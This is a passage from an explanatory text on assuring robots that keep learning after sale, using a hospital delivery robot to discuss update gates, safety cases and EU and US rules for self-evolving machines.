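With the two-weight policy, this can happen in two nights. Suppose that each night w₁ may change by up to 0.1 and w₂ by up to 0.5 from the previous night's values. After the first night, the weights could be 0.9 and 2.5, so waiting scores 4.5 and the robot still waits. After the second night, they could be 0.8 and 2.0, so waiting scores 3.2 and the robot drives at the person. SafeAdapt prevents this by measuring the limits from the original weights, so w₁ can never fall below 0.9, however many nights the robot trains.

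Rules based on performance can also let small losses add up. Qin and colleagues' gate allows a 10% loss of reward relative to the current version. Seven such losses in a row would leave 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the original reward. Their rollback trigger might not activate during a steady decline either. If performance falls by 5% in every round, it is always about 10% below the median of the last three rounds, within the permitted 15%. After 30 rounds, the robot would retain about 21% of its original performance. Under ROBO-COP's rule, three adopted updates could take a protected skill from 90% to 60%.

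ROBO-COP retrains every candidate from the original pretrained weights, so damage from one round of training doesn't carry over directly into the next. But the recordings it trains on come from later policies, and the standard for adopting a candidate still depends on the latest version.

Engineers can stop the slide by comparing each version with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor. If the original hospital robot avoided drip stands in 99% of tests, they could require at least 98% from every later version. A fixed standard can still let the weights move far from their original values. Engineers could calculate a new SafeAdapt box around each new policy, and as long as every box uses the same list of unsafe actions, the robot will never prefer one of those actions.

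Without such a proof, a simple cap on how far the weights may move from their original values is less useful. A small change in weights can alter many decisions, so the cap would have to be very tight to limit behaviour, and would then block harmless changes too.

### What the robot can no longer learn

Even a proven box excludes safe policies. In the two-weight example, weights of 0.5 and 5 give waiting a score of 5, so the robot would wait, but 0.5 is far outside the permitted range for w₁. If the best policy for a new ward had these weights, the robot could never learn it. Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't guarantee that the box contains a policy good at either the old task or the new one.

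A gate restricts adaptation less, because a robot whose update is rejected can collect more data and try again. On three of the four simulated tasks where ROBO-COP rejected its first candidate update, it adopted the next one. ROBO-COP also outperformed the schedule that adopted every update, which suggests that checks can improve learning, although it chose better moments to train as well.

Protecting too much can be harmful. Nguyen and colleagues argue that robots have to forget some things, such as the calibration of a gripper that the hospital has replaced. If the protected list contained the old gripping force, the robot would fail with the new gripper. The list should therefore describe results, such as not dropping or crushing the box, and people have to revise it when the work changes.

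Tests of a safety limit should also check whether the robot can still do its job. Qin and colleagues built a safety layer that removed 98 to 100% of rule violations on five tasks, but later found that it did this by blocking the robot's movements. They had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace, and they counted violations without recording whether the robot completed any task.

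It would be sensible to choose which parts of the hospital robot may keep learning according to how much harm a bad update to each could do. Nightly training could adjust routes and grips in removable modules, once each update had been compared with both the previous day's version and the original standard. The parts that detect people and control when the robot stops would stay frozen. If those parts no longer suited the hospital, the engineers would have to retrain them away from the wards and repeat the full set of tests before the robot went back to work.

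## What law and safety cases require of machines that change after sale

The law limits the hospital and its supplier's choice of which parts of the robot may learn. Anyone who sells machines in the European Union has to show that they are safe, and from 20 January 2027 the rules will mention learning explicitly. On that date, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a directive from 2006. Machines already on the market under the old directive can stay there.

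The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) identifies two problems that the directive left open. Software updates can change how a machine behaves after sale, and manufacturers may be unable to assess the risks of machine learning fully before sale.

### Foreseen changes and safety functions

Under the new regulation, the risk assessment for a machine with "self-evolving behaviour", a term the regulation doesn't define, must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale as part of the behaviour's intended evolution. The hospital robot's manufacturer intends the robot to find faster routes and better grips, so the manufacturer would have to consider that a faster route may lead through a crowded ward and that a firmer grip may crush a box.

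The manufacturer can't list every month of experience the robot might have, but it could let simulated copies of the robot learn in several difficult hospitals and test the resulting policies, as Demougeot and colleagues did with a simpler learning program. This would show what kinds of change the training tends to produce, though not all of them.

Another provision covers unintended changes. The control system must prevent the machine from modifying its own settings or rules, including while it learns, where this could lead to a hazardous situation. Read literally, this is very strict. If a policy's weights count as settings, an update that made a robot stop steering around drip stands would break the rule, and no set of tests can prove that such an update will never happen. However, the regulation accepts that the state of the art may put an objective out of reach, in which case the manufacturer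 must come as close to it as possible.

Whether a learning machine needs independent assessment depends on what the learning part does. A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that if a system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function through machine learning, the assessment must involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised to assess products. The hospital robot would need a notified body if its nightly training changed the camera network that triggers the brakes. If a fixed laser scanner triggered the brakes and the training changed only grips and routes, the learning would not by itself require one.

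If a manufacturer's risk assessment relies on behaviour the robot has learned to protect patients from collisions, the learned policy arguably performs a safety function. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to assign that protection to parts that do not change after sale. But the policy can also cause harm that those parts do not prevent, such as spilling infectious samples, and the manufacturer may be the only one to assess that risk.

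Whether freezing a network avoids the stricter procedure is disputed. Intertek (2025), a testing company, interprets "self-evolving" to include most trained networks, even those that stop learning before sale. The regulation's recitals exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition while it is in use, but it is less clear that anyone "programmed" it in the ordinary sense. Intertek's reading is possible, though the company also sells the assessments that this reading would require.

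### Evidence that the robot stays within its task

A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The hospital robot's movement space is fairly easy to define: four floors, the reach of its arm and a maximum speed. A fixed component could block every command outside these limits, and engineers could test it by inserting forbidden commands, as NASA's engineers did with their limiter.

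The task space is harder to check. A manufacturer might define the task as carrying closed boxes of up to five kilograms between listed rooms. A separate program could compare each instruction with this definition before the policy receives it. It would be much harder to confirm that the resulting movement belongs to the task, for example that the gripper closes on a box and not someone's sleeve.

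Evidence of this kind supports only a limited claim, because a robot can hit a drip stand on its way to the laboratory while on a permitted floor and doing a permitted task.

The regulation also requires that people can correct such a machine at any time. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years, so it would list more than 1,800 versions if the network that detects people changed every night. Neither record-keeping duty clearly covers a delivery policy that performs no safety function, although the machine must still collect evidence of changes to its installed software.

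Authorities can request source code when they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language that people can understand, which doesn't describe the weights of a neural network. An inspector who received only the code could see how the robot learns, but would also need the stored weights and memory to reproduce what it did on a particular day.

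### When an update counts as a substantial modification

Someone who modifies a machine substantially has to carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change after sale is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
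- it makes specified protective measures necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

An ordinary nightly update probably doesn't count as substantial, because the manufacturer planned the training. One could argue that it didn't plan the particular update that made the robot hit drip stands, but that update would still be substantial only if the remedy were a new guard or something similar. If engineers could solve the problem by restoring yesterday's policy, this third condition would not be met.

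The definition works well for a factory that bolts a stronger motor onto a press, but it would seldom cover a bad policy. The manufacturer must still correct, withdraw or recall a robot it sold if it has reason to believe the robot doesn't comply, and inform the authorities if the robot presents a risk. But these duties begin once somebody has noticed the problem, whereas a new assessment would come before the robot went back to work.

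Official guidance doesn't yet settle these questions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page that tracks the Commission's forthcoming guide, reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026. One chapter covers two points of the section on control systems, resistance to outside influences (including attacks) and the log of software versions, but not the points on learning or on the task and movement space. The editors of the draft on AI-based safety functions had not yet fully agreed on it. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

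### Changes determined in advance in the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system or its performance that the provider had determined by the time of the first assessment and included in the technical documentation. Under Annex IV, the documentation must describe these changes in detail, along with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

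A provider cannot specify the weights a robot will learn after sale, but it could state which parts may change, how much their performance may shift and which tests every new version has to pass. Those details would give an assessor something to check, which a statement that "the robot may improve with experience" would not.

This exception doesn't apply directly to the hospital robot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products that mainly follow their own sector's law, so most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply to machinery directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

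The Commission has to reflect provisions including those on technical documentation, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but it does not have to reflect Article 43. A machinery manufacturer might therefore have to describe its planned changes in detail without gaining the AI Act's exception for them. It would still depend on the looser words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation.

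Medical devices stay on the original list. From 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for such products begin to apply, the exception in Article 43(4) will be relevant to any surgical robot with a high-risk system that keeps learning. The 2026 regulation also creates a separate code for AI systems "that learn from their environment". Notified bodies use the code to specify the kinds of system they are applying to assess.

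### Change control plans in the United States

US law on medical devices uses a similar idea. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. They can then make the changes the plan describes without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. A delivery robot would not normally be a medical device, but a hospital could still ask its supplier for a similar plan.

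| Part of the plan | What it contains | Possible entry for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Nightly training may adjust grips and routes; person detection and braking stay fixed |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | Release a new policy only if tests show that it avoids drip stands at least 98% of the time; otherwise keep the old one |
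| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Fewer dropped boxes, weighed against the possible loss of a safe habit |

The FDA also recommends stating whether updates happen automatically and whether all devices receive the same updates. The second point matters for robots that learn separately, because two machines that start out identical can differ within weeks.

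An early public example is Caption Guidance, which uses AI to tell people how to move an ultrasound probe when imaging the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and its manufacturer used a predetermined change control plan for later modifications. Like a robot policy, the program turns images into instructions for movement. But a person moves the probe and can ignore a bad instruction, so the example provides little evidence about how a plan would work for a machine that acts alone.

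The protocol has to contain numbers that are hard to choose. To show with 95% confidence that a policy avoids drip stands at least 98% of the time, the engineers could require 149 random tests without a miss. A policy that avoids them 99% of the time would pass this test on only about 22% of nights, so the robot would usually have to reject a good update. With 1,000 tests and up to 12 misses allowed, the same policy would pass about four times in five, at roughly the same confidence. That many tests is practical only in simulation, so the engineers would also have to justify the simulator in their plan.

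A plan agreed in advance also can't include a test for a behaviour that nobody thought to protect. It is more convincing for narrow changes, such as a new grip for a known box, than for a policy whose whole behaviour may shift overnight.

### From a safety case to a dynamic one

A manufacturer needs to show how its tests, limits and procedures support the claim that the robot is safe. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An assurance case is more general and can also cover requirements such as reliability. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) cites examples from nuclear energy, medical devices, air traffic control and defence.

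A safety case for a heating system illustrates the structure. The argument divides the main claim, that the system is safe, into three smaller claims: the control function is safe, the monitoring function is safe, and the two functions are independent. Simulations, tests and a formal proof support these claims. The independence claim is easy to forget, but it is needed because two functions that are safe separately might be dangerous when combined.

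A safety case for the hospital robot could contain the claims below. Only some of the evidence loses its value when the policy changes.

| Claim | Evidence | After a nightly update |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before stationary obstacles | Tests of the brakes, the scanner and the braking rule | Still valid if none of these parts has changed |
| The policy cannot interfere with braking | Design documents and measurements of reaction time | Needs a new check if both use the same computer |
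| The policy keeps its safe habits | Scenario tests of one version | Applies only to the old version until engineers repeat the tests |
| The tests represent the hospital | Surveys of the building and records of deliveries | May become outdated if the robot starts to use other routes |

In a static safety case, the manufacturer completes the argument before the robot starts work and revises it by hand when something important changes. If the robot were updated every night, the argument would soon be out of date. A dynamic safety case keeps the argument linked to current evidence, so that a failed or missing test shows which claim is missing support.

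Calinescu and colleagues' ENTRUST method automates part of this. Before the system starts work, engineers verify the controller that will adapt it and write a partial assurance case. When conditions change, the controller uses a probabilistic model to analyse the possible configurations, selects one that meets the requirements and generates the evidence needed to complete the case for that configuration.

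Calinescu and colleagues tried ENTRUST on two proof-of-concept systems. The first, an unmanned underwater vehicle for monitoring the ocean, tracked how often its sensors delivered measurements and could switch them on or off and change its speed. The second, a currency-trading system built from several online services, tracked how quickly and reliably each service responded and could replace one with another. The requirements of both systems included cost and safety. The researchers conclude that the method can be used to develop self-adaptive software and generate dynamic assurance cases in different fields.

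Their two systems were much easier to assure than a robot that retrains its policy. Engineers can model a combination of sensor settings and speed and check it with a program, but they can't do this for a new set of weights in a vision-language-action model. ENTRUST also assumes that the underlying system and its requirements are correct, so it wouldn't detect a missing requirement, such as keeping the blood samples upright.

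The basic arrangement could still work for the hospital robot if scenario tests replaced the formal model. Software would attach each night's results to the claims they support and block the release if a claim lacked current evidence. Some of the parts exist, including the provenance software described earlier, which links every test result to a robot configuration, and RoboLineage, which compares each policy with its predecessor. The evidence would be statistical and therefore weaker than a check of every configuration.

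### Robot standards and the case for adapting certification

Technical standards usually turn general legal duties into specific tests. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard listed by the Commission is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised standard under the regulation yet addresses AI, although the safety requirements still apply in full. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards listed under the AI Act, if any exist.

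Existing robot standards help mainly with the parts of a robot that don't change after sale. ISO 10218 for industrial robots, revised in 2025, and ISO 13482 for personal care robots, from 2014, cover protective functions such as stopping and limiting speed or force. A manufacturer can show before sale that these functions work, which suits a robot with a fixed shield around a learned policy but is less useful for deciding whether an updated policy should replace the current one. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 and focused on driverless vehicles, comes closer to covering such updates because it requires the manufacturer to maintain a safety case throughout the product's life.

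Some manufacturers have approached certification by excluding learning after deployment. Experts from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway company SNCF contributed to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), which considers only systems that finish learning before they go into service and calls this restriction "reasonable and pragmatic". The paper argues that even these systems are difficult to certify, because data rather than written instructions largely determine how they behave. An inspector can compare a conventional program with its requirements line by line, but can't check a trained model's weights this way.

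Their restriction was meant as a first step, so it doesn't imply that learning robots can never be certified. Calinescu and colleagues are more optimistic about systems that change, provided each change comes with new evidence. The two positions are compatible. Certification can already accommodate a machine whose permitted changes are few enough to check, but neither group shows how to certify one whose policy may change in ways nobody has described.

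Predictability is another reason to limit changes, even those that pass every test. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, argue that people must be able to predict what a robot will do. They point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. A robot can also become less predictable without making a mistake. If it has waited behind beds for months, a nurse may step out in front of a bed without looking. If an update then teaches the robot to pass beds, it could surprise her the next morning, even if it passed them safely in tests.

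The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring machines with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way. A light on the side where the robot is about to pass might be enough for the nurse, but a visitor who has never seen the robot would also have to understand it.
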